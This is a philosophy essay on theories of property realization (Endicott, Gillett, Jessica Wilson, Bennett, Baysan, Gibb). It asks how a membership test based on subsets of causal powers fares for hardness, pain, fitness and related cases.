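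Endicott's own definition has two main requirements. Given the background conditions, the parts and their properties must make it necessary that the whole has the property. They must also explain why it does, through a kind of part-whole explanation that scientists actually use. These explanations range from simple aggregates to mechanisms, which Endicott distinguishes with the help of William Wimsatt's criteria. Swapping two grains of a sand pile doesn't change its mass, so the pile is an aggregate with respect to mass. Swapping a neuron's ion channels with the molecules that carry signals between neurons would stop the neuron from transmitting, so it is a mechanism. Endicott's definition also covers diamonds, which aren't mechanisms in this sense.

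Endicott argues that scientists' interests affect which facts an explanation mentions but do not create those facts. For membership, this is a good enough answer to the worry that realization depends on those interests, which would violate the demand that a test not depend on anyone's wishes. Whether the lattice scratches glass is unaffected by a chemist's choice to cite bonds or a physicist's choice to cite electrons.

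An agent could apply Endicott's definition if its new model contained laws for calculating what an arrangement of parts will do. It could then work out from the bonds whether a lattice would scratch glass, much as a chemist adds up dipoles. Without such laws, knowing that wholes have their powers in virtue of their parts would not help it much.

In *Moving beyond the subset model of Realization*, Gillett (2010) again attacked the subset account, on the grounds of what he calls qualitative distinctness. The potassium channel's powers differ in kind from those of its sub-units, so the channel's powers cannot be a subset of the sub-units'. Gillett concludes that the subset account misdescribes how properties make up other properties in mechanistic explanations, and that relying on it in wider debates about science will cause philosophers trouble. The argument succeeds against anyone who looks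 for the channel's powers in its separate sub-units, but it doesn't refute someone who attributes those powers to the structure of the whole channel.

Polger's *Mechanisms and explanatory realization relations* (2010), in the same issue of *Synthese*, distinguished descriptive accounts of realization from explanatory ones. According to Endicott, Polger objects that Gillett describes when one thing depends on another but not how or why it does. Polger also argued that Gillett's account is incompatible with an influential account of mechanisms by Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver, which Gillett had cited in support. Endicott reports that the difficulty is that Gillett's account does not separate aggregates from mechanisms. Polger prefers the role-filler view but grants that the dimensioned account seems better at explaining wholes by their parts.

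Aizawa, replying to other critics who made a similar complaint, insists that the contribution of powers is the explanation they want. A good description would be enough for a membership test, however, because an agent needs to know whether something is hard but doesn't need to know why. The phrase "in virtue of" is too vague for the agent to determine even whether something is hard.

### Joining roles to parts

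Endicott thinks that the two accounts answer different questions. A flat account says what a property is, by giving its causal role and identifying what fills that role. A dimensioned account says how the role comes to be filled. *Flat Versus Dimensioned* combines them in a three-place relation:

G realizes F in s in virtue of properties P₁, …, Pₙ of the parts of s.

For the diamond, F is hardness, G is the lattice structure, and the Ps are properties of the carbon atoms. In Endicott's second example, a computer's structure of logic gates realizes its processing of an argument that contains "or", in virtue of what the individual circuits can do.

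Shoemaker objected to the dimensioned account on the grounds that a realizer must be sufficient for what it realizes, and no property of a single atom suffices for hardness. He proposed instead that the realizer is a microphysical state of affairs, which consists of many small things having many properties. Endicott replies that Gillett can say the atoms' properties together suffice for hardness. He adds that the complex of atoms in the three-place relation closely resembles Shoemaker's state of affairs, so the two sides are very close on this point.

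Weak Emergence, the subset schema in Jessica Wilson's *Two schemas for metaphysical emergence*, avoids Gillett's counterexample because its base is the whole micro-configuration. A carbon lattice has the power to scratch glass and the power to produce carbon dioxide when it burns. Hardness includes only the first, since cubic boron nitride is very hard but contains no carbon. The powers of hardness are a subset of the lattice's powers, so no single atom needs the power to scratch glass.

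This approach can still use part-whole relations. Jessica Wilson lists Gillett's part-whole determination among several candidate accounts of how higher-level features depend on lower-level ones. One could therefore use the parts to explain how a lattice gets its powers, and the subset relation to explain which of those powers belong to hardness.

Someone might still ask whether the lattice and the diamond are the same individual, as the first flat condition requires. Endicott treats them as identical, but allows that they might merely coincide, as some philosophers think a statue coincides with the clay it is made of. Either way the same lumps of carbon are hard. We can therefore adapt the subset test by writing Pow(K) for the powers that a thing has because its parts form the arrangement K:

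R(S) = {K : S ⊆ Pow(K)}.

We cannot find Pow(K) by pooling the powers that each part has alone. If we did, diamond and graphite would come out alike.

### Realizers that reach outside the thing

Every realizer discussed so far has been inside the thing whose property it realizes. Shoemaker's distinction between core and total realizers raises the question of how far a realizer extends. Robert Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, explains the distinction in terms of systems, such as the circulatory system. The core realizer is a state of the part of the system we can most readily identify as causally crucial, and the total realizer is a state of the system that is sufficient for the property.

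If a person's blood pressure is 120/80, the core realizer might be a strong heart together with clogged arteries. These alone do not guarantee that reading, because the rest of the circulatory system also affects it. The total realizer is a state of the whole system. It excludes toenail length, which is not a state of that system, and the oxygen in the air, which is only a background condition. Strictly speaking, even the total realizer is sufficient for the reading only when the background conditions hold.

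A test of membership should use total realizers, because core realizers are not sufficient and which part we "most readily identify" depends on what we know and what we are asking.

Robert Wilson argues that some total realizers extend beyond the individual that has the property. On the usual view, realizers are sufficient for the properties they realize and consist entirely of intrinsic physical states of the individual. Fitness, an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce, makes it hard to keep both claims. One organism might have a 0.7 probability of surviving and 2.2 expected offspring, while a physically identical organism in a harsher place has lower values for both. So no intrinsic state is sufficient for a given level of fitness. Wilson concludes that the realizer is wide, meaning it includes something like the organism's niche.

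A person can perform a social action, such as voting or withdrawing money from a bank, by signing a piece of paper. Even the core realizer of such an action includes a pen and paper outside the person's body, and the total realizer includes an electoral or banking system.

A defender of the usual view could keep the realizer inside the individual and count the niche or the bank as a background condition. Robert Wilson replies that this makes realization far too easy, because with suitable background conditions the firing of a single neuron could realize pain, anxiety or the belief that trees are green. The warm stone raised the same difficulty, since it could make a person wince if someone supplied the right wiring. Both cases show that we need a limit on what may count as background.

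Robert Wilson's limit depends on what belongs to the system, and the 2004 paper admits that the notion of a system may not be robust enough to set that limit. A digestive system is plausibly an individual with its own parts, but predators and their prey form an individual only if the term is stretched. An agent that could decide where a system ends would have another way to influence the verdict.

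### What realizes hardness?

The accounts differ on what realizes hardness. Hardness presumably has no wide realizer, so on Robert Wilson's account a hard object's surroundings matter to its hardness only as background.

| Account | What realizes a diamond's hardness |
|---|---|
| Flat accounts | one property of the diamond, such as its lattice structure |
| Dimensioned account | the properties and relations of its atoms, taken together |
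| Endicott's synthesis | the lattice structure, in virtue of the atoms' properties |
| Jessica Wilson's subset account | a feature of the whole arrangement of atoms |
| Polger and Shapiro's view | the diamond itself |
| Robert Wilson's account | a state of the relevant system, given suitable background conditions |

These differences need not affect which objects are hard, provided that everyone defines hardness by the same powers and agrees that a diamond gets those powers from its atoms. A thing has the structural property of being arranged as K exactly when its parts are arranged as K. Each arrangement that makes things hard on the dimensioned account therefore corresponds to one structural property on a flat account, so the same objects count as hard on both accounts.

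For fitness, the choice does affect the verdict, because the same arrangement K can qualify as fit in one place and not in another. The realizer set must therefore contain pairs (K, E), where E describes the surroundings. An agent that recorded only K after finding a fit polar bear in the Arctic would also count an identical bear in the Sahara as fit.

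## When do two things share a causal power?

The subset test compares the powers of a configuration with the powers in S, so anyone who applies it must be able to tell when two powers are the same. Anna's pain and her C-fibre firing both have the power to make her pull her hand away. Philosophers have argued more about whether this is one token power or two than about when powers are of the same type, because they hoped to solve a problem about mental causation. But an agent that wants to know whether a Martian is in pain has to compare powers across different bodies, where only types can match.

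### Is there anything left for pain to do?

Suppose we trace the movement of Anna's hand back through her muscles and motor nerves. We will presumably arrive at a neural event, and then at the causes of that event, without ever finding a gap that only a pain could fill. Kim's exclusion problem builds on this sort of observation. Bennett (2024), in *Emergence, Exclusion, and the Proper Subset of Powers Strategy*, presents it as five claims that cannot all be true:

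- Distinctness: mental properties are distinct from physical properties.
- Efficacy: mental events have effects, some of them physical, and at least some of these effects are due to the events' mental properties.
- Completeness: for any physical effect, some physical cause is enough to bring it about.
- Exclusion: if an event has several sufficient causes that are not causally related to each other, they overdetermine it.
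- Nonoverdetermination: mental causes do not routinely share their effects with other causes in this way.

Two causes overdetermine an effect when each would have been enough alone, as when two children throw rocks that hit a window at the same moment. Completeness implies that the movement of Anna's hand has a sufficient physical cause. Efficacy and Distinctness imply that it also has a mental cause, distinct from the physical one. Exclusion then implies that the two causes overdetermine the movement, which contradicts Nonoverdetermination.

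A believer in Strong Emergence can deny Completeness, since on that view pain has a power that no physical state has. Some physicalists accept overdetermination and try to show that it is harmless. In *How Counterpart Theory Saves Nonreductive Physicalism*, Tiehen remarks that nobody starts with the intuition that overdetermination happens on a massive scale, though he admits that its defenders deserve a better argument than that. Subset theorists deny Exclusion, so they have to explain why pain and C-fibre firing are unlike the two rocks.

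Their explanation is that the pain's power to move the hand is the same token power as the firing's. In one of Bennett's examples, Billy and Suzy hold hands and throw one rock that they own together, so only one rock hits the window. In another, Inez García-Johnson wins the local race, and the García family and the Johnson family can both celebrate a winner, but the race has only one.

Two things share a causal power only if one and the same power belongs to both. A rock has fewer powers than a phone of similar size, since it cannot make calls, but if we throw both at a window, they can still overdetermine its breaking. So pain's having fewer powers than its realizer is not enough to rule out overdetermination. Neither is its having powers exactly like some of the realizer's. Two indiscernible rocks, thrown in the same way at almost the same spot, have powers of almost all the same types,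 and they are the standard case of overdetermination.

### Bennett and Wilson on counting powers

Bennett likes the solution but thinks it assumes more than it appears to. It requires token powers that we can count and track from one property to another. She finds it hard not to picture these powers as "pebbles in a bucket", though she doesn't argue that they don't exist. She objects that Jessica Wilson presents the solution as if it required no more than believing in causation.

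Bennett prefers a test that does not mention powers. Two causes c₁ and c₂ overdetermine an effect e only if both of these conditionals are true:

- if c₁ had happened without c₂, e would still have happened;
- if c₂ had happened without c₁, e would still have happened.

Neither conditional may be vacuously true, meaning true merely because its "if" clause describes something impossible. The two rocks meet this condition, since either would have broken the window without the other. But if C-fibre firing makes pain necessary, C-fibres cannot fire without pain, so the conditional that supposes they do is vacuous. The firing and the pain therefore do not overdetermine the movement of Anna's hand.

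Wilson (2024), in *Author Meets Critics Session on Metaphysical Emergence*, replies that the test gives the wrong result for firing squads, where everyone shoots so that no individual is to blame. Similarly, Billy and Suzy could make a pact that each will throw only if the other does. In the closest possible worlds in which Suzy doesn't throw, Billy doesn't either. When both throw, they plainly overdetermine the breaking, so Wilson concludes that passing the test is not necessary for overdetermination.

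This counterexample seems to fail. Bennett's conditional concerns what would have happened if Billy had thrown and Suzy hadn't, not just what would have happened if Suzy hadn't thrown. If Billy had thrown alone, he would have broken the pact, but he would still have broken the window. The pact makes this situation unlikely but not impossible, so both conditionals are non-vacuously true. The same reasoning applies to a soldier who fires alone.

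Wilson also objects that the truth of such conditionals depends on context, because context affects which possible worlds we count as close. The objection is fair, but her own claim that thirst makes a distinctive difference relies on what would have happened if something else had realized thirst.

A better objection is that the test depends on a disputed claim about necessity. Some philosophers think that the laws of nature settle what powers a property has and could have been different. Suppose that under slightly different laws Anna's C-fibres would still make her pull her hand away but would not make her wince. If pain requires both powers, her C-fibres could then fire without pain and still make her hand move. Both conditionals might then be non-vacuously true, and Bennett's test would no longer rule out that the pain and the firing overdetermine the movement. Conversely, a dualist who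 thinks that brain states make pain necessary could pass the test as easily as a physicalist, which Bennett did not intend.

Wilson maintains that talk of powers is only shorthand for what a feature can contribute to an effect in given circumstances, so even someone who thinks that causation is nothing but regularity can identify one token power with another. The pain and the firing occur in the same circumstances and precede the same single movement, so the two regularities overlap on this occasion. Broader patterns of regularity can then justify identifying the powers without identifying the pain with the firing. Wilson adds that the pain and the firing are two causes whose contributions overlap, and that the power they share is not itself the cause.

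It is doubtful whether this meets the challenge. Two rocks that hit a window together also have a single effect in more or less the same circumstances, so we must rely almost entirely on the broader patterns to tell one power from two. The most obvious pattern is that rocks often fly singly, whereas C-fibres (we are supposing) never fire without pain. But that is very close to the fact Bennett's test relies on. Wilson can keep her powers neutral, but then it is unclear whether they explain much more than Bennett's conditionals do.

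The two philosophers agree that the subset strategy does not show that pain has any powers. The definition of Weak Emergence requires a non-empty subset of powers, so a sceptic will deny that pain meets this requirement. Wilson argues separately for the powers of particular phenomena, such as conscious states and ordinary objects.

An agent that only wants to know whether the Martian is in pain doesn't need to settle this dispute. No one thinks that the Martian and Anna share token powers, so the agent is looking for powers that match in type. The two indiscernible rocks are a good model of this, though they were no help as a model of pain and its realizer.

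### Which property confers the power?

If Anna's pain gives her the power to pull her hand away, and her C-fibre firing gives her that power too, she might seem to have it twice. Towl calls this the problem of double-counting and finds versions of it in the work of John Heil, Frank Hofmann, and Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives. Treating the two token powers as identical removes the duplicate, but the pain then seems to contribute nothing. If we can account for all of Anna's powers by citing physical properties, then by Occam's razor it seems we should not posit the pain at all.

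Towl answers that pain still explains what Anna and the Martian have in common. This is reasonable, but the defence of pain then depends on our being able to say when powers in different bodies are of the same type.

The philosopher Paul Audi doubts that the subset account can make pain both nothing over and above its realizer and causally effective, even if the two share a single token power. Physicalists want the realizer to come first, so that Anna is in pain because her C-fibres are firing. Audi argues that the realizer can come first only if conferring a power is a substantive relation, in which a property determines that its bearer has the power. But then the pain and the firing both determine that Anna has the same power. If the firing is enough to do this, the pain has nothing left to confer, and the exclusion problem about causing movements is replaced by one about conferring powers.

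One could deny that conferring a power is something two properties can compete to do. Towl is wary of saying that properties "bestow" powers, since bestowing is an event that happens at a time. On Audi's view, however, anyone who denies the competition can no longer hold that the realizer is prior to the property it realizes. This is a serious argument against physicalists who want both to avoid the competition and to keep that priority. It matters less for membership, since the agent has to know only that a thing with P would have the powers in S, not whether P alone confers them.

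### The same power in a different body

Shoemaker's criterion of identity for conditional powers, which Gibb adopts, is the one that kept the warm stone from sharing a power with pain. In symbols, if A is the power to do p on condition of having the properties in a set Q, and B is the power to do p′ on condition of having those in Q′, then

A = B if and only if p = p′ and Q = Q′.

The criterion is exact, but it assumes that we can already recognize the same p and the same Q. To recognize the same Q, we have to know when two properties are the same, and Shoemaker holds that they are the same when they bestow the same conditional powers. This is circular. Suppose we want to check that Anna's knife and the Martian's are made of the same material. We compare what the materials would enable a thing to do if it were knife-shaped. To check that "knife-shaped" means the same property in both cases,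 we compare what that shape would enable a thing to do if it were made of steel.

Such a circle need not be vicious. Lewis's detective introduced X, Y and Z together, each partly in terms of the others, and the listeners could still work out who they were. But they already understood words such as "attic". To identify many properties and powers together, we also need some terms that we already understand, and the obvious candidates are terms for effects, such as cuts and movements. The criterion presupposes that we understand these terms, because p is a power to produce some effect and the criterion doesn't specify when two effects are the same.

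We also need a limit on which conditions count. Gibb considers the property of being knife-shaped and made of butter. In correspondence, Shoemaker suggested that this property does bestow the power to cut wood if made of steel. Gibb objects that nothing can be made of both butter and steel, so the conditional is only vacuously true. By the same reasoning, the butter knife would have the power to turn wood invisible if made of steel. An agent that accepted such conditionals could attribute any power to almost any configuration by attaching a condition that the configuration cannot meet.

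### How finely should we describe an effect?

Whether the states behind different movements share a causal power depends on how we describe the movements. For example, four things might move on a hot stove: Anna pulls her hand off, a Martian pulls back a hydraulic arm, a strip made of two metals bends up off the hot plate because one metal expands more than the other, and a drop of water skitters towards the cooler edge.

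| Description of the effect | Which of the four have a state with the power to produce it |
|---|---|
| every particle of a hand follows one exact path | Anna, on one occasion |
| a biceps contracts | Anna |
| an arm moves away from something hot | Anna and the Martian |
| something moves away from something hot | all four |
| something moves | all four, and almost anything else |

If powers are described in full physical detail, no two realizers of pain share one. Even two of Anna's burns will differ, since her hand never takes exactly the same path twice. If S contained a power described in this way, pain would have at most one realizer. Under the loosest description in the table, even the water drop shares a power with Anna's C-fibres. Things that share a power under one description still share it under a looser one, so loosening the descriptions can add realizers but never remove them.

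If we treat the four movements as distinct effects, a description can sort them into groups, with effects in the same group counting as the same. Four effects can be grouped in 15 ways. Five of these put Anna's movement with the Martian's, and only two of those five keep both the strip's and the drop's movements out of that group. Ten effects can be grouped in 115,975 ways, compared with the 1,024 translation maps from ten new states to warm and cold.

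Requiring a test to ignore labels narrows the choice of groupings, but not helpfully. If a rule uses only the fact that the four effects are distinct, it can group them in just two of the 15 possible ways. It can keep them all apart or put them all together, which correspond to the top and bottom of the table. Every other grouping puts some pair of effects together and keeps a third apart from them, so swapping the label of the third with that of one of the pair changes the grouping. To produce one of these intermediate groupings, a rule has to use facts about what the effects are like, such as distances and temperatures, and somebody has to say which of these facts matter.

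### Can anything fix the right description?

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block doubts that any description of a mind's inputs and outputs is both specific enough to exclude things without minds and general enough to include everything with one. Block calls a description chauvinist if it excludes genuine minds and liberal if it admits too much. Functionalists often describe outputs as movements of arms and legs, but snakes have neither, and we can easily imagine intelligent creatures that communicate by emitting strong magnetic fields. Separate descriptions for each actual species would not cover merely possible creatures and would not explain what all creatures in pain have in common.

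The most liberal standard would require only that a system have some inputs and outputs, related to its inner states in the right pattern. Block imagines a rich sheik who takes control of Bolivia's economy and arranges its finances so that their causal pattern matches that of his own mind. He can use any economic quantities, even the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments. Block takes it as given that Bolivia's economy would still have no mental states. The example suggests a problem with defining all the powers together solely by their place in a pattern.

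Block also has a more general argument against physical descriptions. He imagines someone so badly burned that they can communicate only by changing the electrical activity of their brain. An exciting thought produces a dot in Morse code, and a dull one produces a dash. The brain is then part of the output device. If mental states share no physical description because so many different things can realize them, the outputs of such devices share none either. Functionalists used the variety of realizers to argue against the theory that pain is a brain state, and Block uses the same point against them.

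If we describe the effects in mental terms, we need to understand the mind before we can apply the test. The list of pain's powers used earlier has this fault, because F was the power to make a creature "show signs of discomfort". We can recognize such signs in a Martian only if we already have some idea of which Martian states are uncomfortable. Replacing F with the power to contract certain facial muscles removes the circularity, but then no state of a Martian without a face can have that power.

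Block says this shifts the burden of proof, but does not claim that it is conclusive. For some categories, such as hardness, the burden is easy to meet. "Leaves a groove in glass" is a physical description that covers both diamond and cubic boron nitride without mentioning hardness. The argument from brain waves has no obvious counterpart here, since a hard object's hardness does not become part of the groove.

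For biological categories, the best answer to Block may come from evolution. In her reply to the philosopher Francesca Bellazzi, Wilson discusses vitamin B12, which has four forms that can each carry out its biochemical functions. Bellazzi suggests that evolution has indirectly selected the relevant chemical powers. Wilson welcomes this as a way to identify some of the powers that matter, and we can extend the idea to how finely we should describe their effects. Perhaps the effect that counts for pain is getting the body away from what is damaging it, since that helped Anna's ancestors survive. This description does not mention pain. It covers the Martian, if Martians evolved under similar dangers, and excludes the metal strip and the water drop.

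But evolution doesn't always settle the matter. If everything hot enough to make Anna's ancestors pull away was also damaging, their survival fits "avoids damage" and "avoids great heat" equally well. Yet the two descriptions don't both fit a creature that thrives in boiling water, or a Martian that somebody built last week and that has no ancestors.

Tiehen thinks a single state can have different powers depending on how we describe it. He identifies Anna's pain with a particular neural firing, as one might identify a dishpan with the piece of plastic it is made of. A scale doesn't count the weight of the dishpan and the plastic twice, because they are one object, and the pain and the firing don't compete as causes for the same reason. Yet we can still say different things about what the state could have been when we describe it as a pain and when we describe it as a firing. Suppose that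 Anna's neural state, P₁, doesn't keep people awake, but a second state that also realizes pain, P₂, does. According to Tiehen, Anna's pain has the power to cause sleep loss if P₂ realizes it. The P₁ instance, described as such, lacks that power because it could not have been a P₂ instance.

On this view pains have more powers than their realizers, which is the reverse of the subset account. If we put all the extra powers into S, the test would reject P₁ because P₁ lacks the power that depends on P₂, and it could reject any other realizer for a similar reason. An agent would have to leave the extra powers out of S.

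Tiehen's way of restricting such powers also brings back the circularity. Suppose an applegator is anything that is either an alligator or an apple. Someone might argue that an apple has the power to devour people, since it is an applegator and an applegator would devour people if an alligator realized it. To block this, Tiehen stipulates that only natural kinds have causal powers, and that being an applegator is not one. He has no non-circular analysis of natural kinds, though he thinks the success of psychology is good evidence that pain is one. It counts in favour of this evidence that it doesn't depend on what an agent wants. But on Tiehen's view, we still need to know which categories are natural kinds before we can say what powers their members have.

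An agent could at least settle on a description before it knows which configurations are easy to produce. This would make it harder to tailor the answer, although an honestly chosen description can still be wrong. For example, "pulls an arm away from something hot" would exclude snakes no matter how early the agent chose it.

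## Are the right causal powers necessary and sufficient for having the property?

Even if an agent has described the powers in S well enough to recognize them in unfamiliar bodies, the subset test can still go wrong in two ways. It would exclude true members of the category if something could be hard without having the powers of hardness, and it would admit things that don't belong if something could have all those powers without being hard.

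### Does a realizer always have the powers?

Power inheritance is the principle that a realizer has every power of the property it realizes. In symbols, if P realizes M, then Pow(M) ⊆ Pow(P). Shoemaker and Jessica Wilson recommend the principle mainly because it would help physicalists explain mental causation. Baysan (2016), in *An Argument for Power Inheritance*, derives it from two premises instead:

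1. If P realizes M, then by the laws of nature everything that has P also has M.
2. A property has the power C if and only if, by the laws of nature, everything with that property has C.

The power to cry, for example, is one of pain's powers, so by the second premise everything in pain has it. If C-fibre firing realizes pain, then by the first premise everything whose C-fibres are firing is in pain, and so has the power to cry. By the second premise, C-fibre firing therefore has that power too. The same argument applies to any other power of pain, and to any other property and its realizer.

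The first premise seems false for C-fibres kept alive in a Petri dish, since the dish is not in pain. Baysan therefore lets P include background conditions, much as a total realizer does. Gillett rejects the premise outright, but it holds for a diamond if the realizer is the lattice structure.

Baysan's reason for the second premise is that properties themselves don't cut bread, but things that have them sometimes do, so a property's powers should depend on what its bearers can do. The premise has to mention laws because if someone destroyed every yellow thing except a mustard bottle, everything yellow could squirt mustard, but squirting mustard would not be a power of yellowness.

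Even with laws included, the premise seems to give properties too many powers. Every magnet has mass, so magnetism would have the power to make a thing fall when dropped. Baysan deals with a similar problem by excluding properties that have no powers at all, but magnetism is not one of those. We could instead count only the powers that a thing has because of the property, which is what Pow(P) originally meant in the subset account. But then the last step of the argument fails. Everything whose C-fibres are firing can cry, but perhaps only because it is in pain, as a believer in Strong Emergence might say.

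For a membership test, the more generous reading is enough. An agent needs to know whether things with P have the powers in S, but not which of their properties gives them those powers. On this reading, brains would pass the test for pain even if pain were strongly emergent, provided the agent knew the laws connecting brains and pain. The test would exclude a true member only if S included a power that some members lack.

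Peter Menzies and Christian List reject power inheritance for a different reason. Suppose a desire for water makes someone reach for a bottle. The person would have reached for it even if a different neural state had realized the desire, so Menzies and List deny that the actual neural state is the proper cause of the reaching. If the neural state therefore lacked the power to produce the reaching, every specific realizer of the desire would fail the test. Baysan answers that a state can give someone a power without being the most proportionate cause of the resulting action. This reply seems right, so the objection doesn't change which states count as realizers.

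### From the powers to the property

Sufficiency is harder to establish. Baysan, in *Causal Powers and the Necessity of Realization*, asks why having P should guarantee having M just because M's powers are among P's. The explanation would have to go like this:

1. Having P guarantees having all of P's powers.
2. Having all of P's powers guarantees having all of M's.
3. Having all of M's powers guarantees having M.

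The second step follows logically because M's powers are a subset of P's. The other two are substantive claims about how properties relate to powers, and the subset account includes neither.

Many defenders of the account accept the causal theory of properties, on which a property's powers make it the property it is. Baysan (2015), in *Realization and Causal Powers*, divides this theory into the claims that no two properties have the same powers and that a property has its powers essentially. The second claim gives us the first step of the explanation. The other claim doesn't give us the third step, because even if no other property has exactly the powers of pain, it doesn't follow that every creature with those powers has pain.

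For example, suppose that heat triggers both a spinal reflex that pulls a creature's hand away and an unrelated spasm that makes it wince. Together, these mechanisms have both of the powers, E and F, that defined pain in the earlier example. The creature is in pain only if the third step is true. Lenny Clapp's version of the causal theory implies that step, because on his version an object has a property if and only if it has every power in the set that constitutes the property. The creature is therefore in pain if E and F constitute pain, but otherwise the test gives a false positive.

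The subset test is therefore sufficient only if something like Clapp's principle holds for the category in question. The principle need not hold for all properties, or in worlds with different laws. For an agent that values hardness, it is enough that, under the actual laws, anything with the powers in S is hard.

Wilson holds that the subset account doesn't depend on any theory of properties. Baysan concedes that the objection is not aimed mainly at Wilson, because she requires only that realizers guarantee what they realize under the actual laws. Baysan wants an explanation that covers every possible world. But a guarantee under the actual laws still needs the third step, restricted to those laws. Wilson avoids this gap in the first clause of Weak Emergence by stipulating that M always accompanies its base, rather than deriving the guarantee from the powers.

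Baysan's demand for an explanation does not by itself change what counts as a realizer. If the third step is true, the test admits the right things whether or not anyone can explain why.

### Natures beyond powers

In addition to its powers, a property might have a quiddity, which is an intrinsic nature independent of anything the property does. Andrew Melnyk and Kevin Morris use this possibility to argue against the subset account. If pain has a quiddity, a physical state could have all of pain's powers without providing the quiddity, and pain would be something over and above the physical state.

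Wilson replies that quiddities make no difference to whether a feature is physically acceptable, because the truths of science don't depend on them. This is convincing for a category like hardness. If hardness had a twin with all the same powers but a different quiddity, the test would count every lattice that realizes one as a realizer of the other. Strictly speaking, the test would admit false members, but no experiment could identify them, and it is hard to see how an agent could have come to value one twin and not the other.

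In *Modelling Property-centric Emergentism*, Wen objects to Wilson's neutrality from the opposite direction. If properties are nothing but sets of powers, then pain is just part of a physical property, which looks like the reduction Wilson wants to avoid. This may be a problem for Wilson's theory of emergence, but whether pain reduces to something physical doesn't affect which creatures are in pain.

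Histories are a more serious problem than quiddities. White (2018), in *The Realization of Qualia, Persons, and Artifacts*, points out that a genuine dollar bill must come from the U.S. Treasury. A molecule-for-molecule copy can work a vending machine equally well, so a test that compares what the two pieces of paper can do counts the copy as genuine. Wilson's reply doesn't help here, because a banknote's origin is an ordinary fact that a court can investigate, even if the note itself shows no trace of it.

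White requires a realizer to be sufficient for every feature that makes the realized property what it is. If some of those features are not causal, on White's view a state with the right powers realizes only the property's powers, not the property itself. White handles categories that depend on history by requiring the realizer to guarantee the history too. The realizer set would then contain pairs (K, H), where K is an arrangement of parts and H is its history, much as the set for fitness had to include an organism's surroundings.

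The repair can also exclude too much. White uses the example of a view of biological functions on which something can have the function of pumping blood only if it descends from structures that natural selection preserved for pumping blood. An artificial heart has no such ancestors, so on this view it lacks the function even though it has the power to pump blood. A patient who needs one will presumably care only about the power. An agent has to decide for each category whether history matters, and the causal theory of properties can't settle that question.

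Polger adds the example of a Turing machine, an abstract computing device that is defined by its formal operations on symbols and doesn't seem to have any causal powers. If it has none, S is empty for the property of being a particular Turing machine, so everything passes the test.

### Four lights and three switches

Even if properties have no hidden natures, Gibb argues that a thing can pass the subset test without having the property. Shoemaker assumes that when we combine two properties, we also combine their powers. Gibb's counterexample is an electrical circuit with three switches. Switch A can be at 1 or 2, switch B at 3 or 4, and switch C at 5 or 6. Three of the four bulbs matter here:

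- The green bulb shines when the switches are at 1, 3 and 5.
- The red bulb shines when they are at 2, 4 and 5.
- The yellow bulb shines when A is at 1 and C is at 5, and also when the switches are at 2, 4 and 5.

Each setting gives the circuit powers that are conditional on the other switches. If we consider only the power to light these bulbs, we get the following:

| Property of the circuit | Powers |
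|---|---|
| A at 1 | yellow if C is at 5; green if B is at 3 and C is at 5 |
| B at 4 | red if A is at 2 and C is at 5; yellow if A is at 2 and C is at 5 |
| A at 1 and B at 4 | yellow if C is at 5 |

The combined property, having A at 1 and B at 4, lacks the power to light the green bulb if B is at 3, because B cannot be at 3 and 4 at once. It lacks both powers in the second row for a similar reason. Its one remaining power is also a power of having A at 1, so on the subset account, having A at 1 realizes the combined property. But a circuit can have A at 1 while B is at 3, and the test would wrongly count that circuit as having the combined property.

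Someone might object that extra wiring would reveal further powers of having B at 4. For example, a conductor with a battery between the red and yellow bulbs would let that setting light the red bulb. Gibb answers by adding a strip of wood that leaves no room for the conductor, and including the strip in both of the properties we are comparing. Gibb thinks the same method will work against any other proposed power. Clapp's principle doesn't solve the problem either, because it implies that the circuit has the combined property even when B is at 3.

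Wilson answers that objections of this kind ignore the first clause of Weak Emergence. Having A at 1 is not a base for the combined property, because it can occur without that property. This answer protects her theory but, as with Anna's burn, an agent can't use the first clause as a test.

Gibb's rule can also exclude true members of a category. Lewis's paralytic passed the test for pain because his neural state would cause wincing if his motor nerves worked. But a complete description of his body includes the damaged nerves, so nothing could fit that description and also have working ones. On Gibb's rule, the whole configuration therefore lacks the power, even though the neural state alone has it. The more fully we describe a configuration, the more conditional powers it loses under this rule, which makes the rule awkward for an agent that tests total realizers.

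One way out, which Gibb considers and rejects, is to ask what the thing itself would do if the condition held, even if it had to lose some of its present properties. A circuit with A at 1 and B at 4 would light the green bulb if somebody moved B to 3 and put C at 5, and it would light the red bulb if somebody moved A to 2 instead. The combined property then keeps the powers of both settings. A circuit with A at 1 and B at 3 lacks the power to light the red bulb when A moves to 2, so it fails the test, as it should. The paralytic passes, because repairing the nerves would restore the wincing.

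Gibb objects that this departs from Shoemaker's definition, which requires the combined property to remain in place when the condition is met. That matters to a defender of Shoemaker, but an agent can use whichever definition classifies things correctly. The agent would have to specify what stays fixed when a condition changes, such as the position of B when someone moves A.

The subset test handles categories such as "disarmed", "sterile" and "silent" badly, because nothing can fail it for having too many powers. A disarmed bomb can dent the floor when someone drops it, but so can an armed one. If S lists only things that disarmed bombs can bring about, an armed bomb will probably have all the powers in S and pass as disarmed. To exclude the armed bomb, S would have to include something like the power to stay intact when someone presses the button, and it is debatable whether that is a power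 or just the lack of one.

### Does being red and square realize being red?

A conjunctive property, such as being red and square, usually has all the powers of the properties it combines. That is why Shoemaker's 2001 definition ruled out conjunctive properties as realizers of their conjuncts. Without some such ban, every property would have a realizer, including the fundamental properties of physics, because we can combine any property with another.

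Baysan shows that this ban may exclude far too much. C-fibre firing had six powers, A to F, and pain had E and F. Suppose there is also a property with only powers A to D. The conjunction of pain with that property has all six powers, so on the causal theory it is the same property as C-fibre firing. C-fibre firing is then a conjunction with pain as a conjunct, and the ban prevents it from realizing pain. The same argument applies to any realizer that has more powers than the property it realizes.

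Shoemaker's first answer is that no genuine property has only the leftover powers. His example is a pigeon that pecks only at scarlet things. Scarlet has the power to attract its pecks, but red in general does not. Nothing can have that power without also having some of the powers of red things, so the leftover powers of scarlet don't form a self-contained set. Baysan replies that we could allow a property to have the leftover powers together with whatever follows from them.

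Shoemaker also offers a repair that allows for such properties. A conjunction realizes one of its conjuncts only if the other conjunct narrows how the first one's powers can operate. For example, whatever turns red into scarlet narrows the experiences a red thing can cause, but being square does not. Baysan objects that this narrowing is the relation between a determinable, such as red, and one of its more specific determinates, such as scarlet. On the subset account, that relation is itself a case of realization, so the repair is circular.

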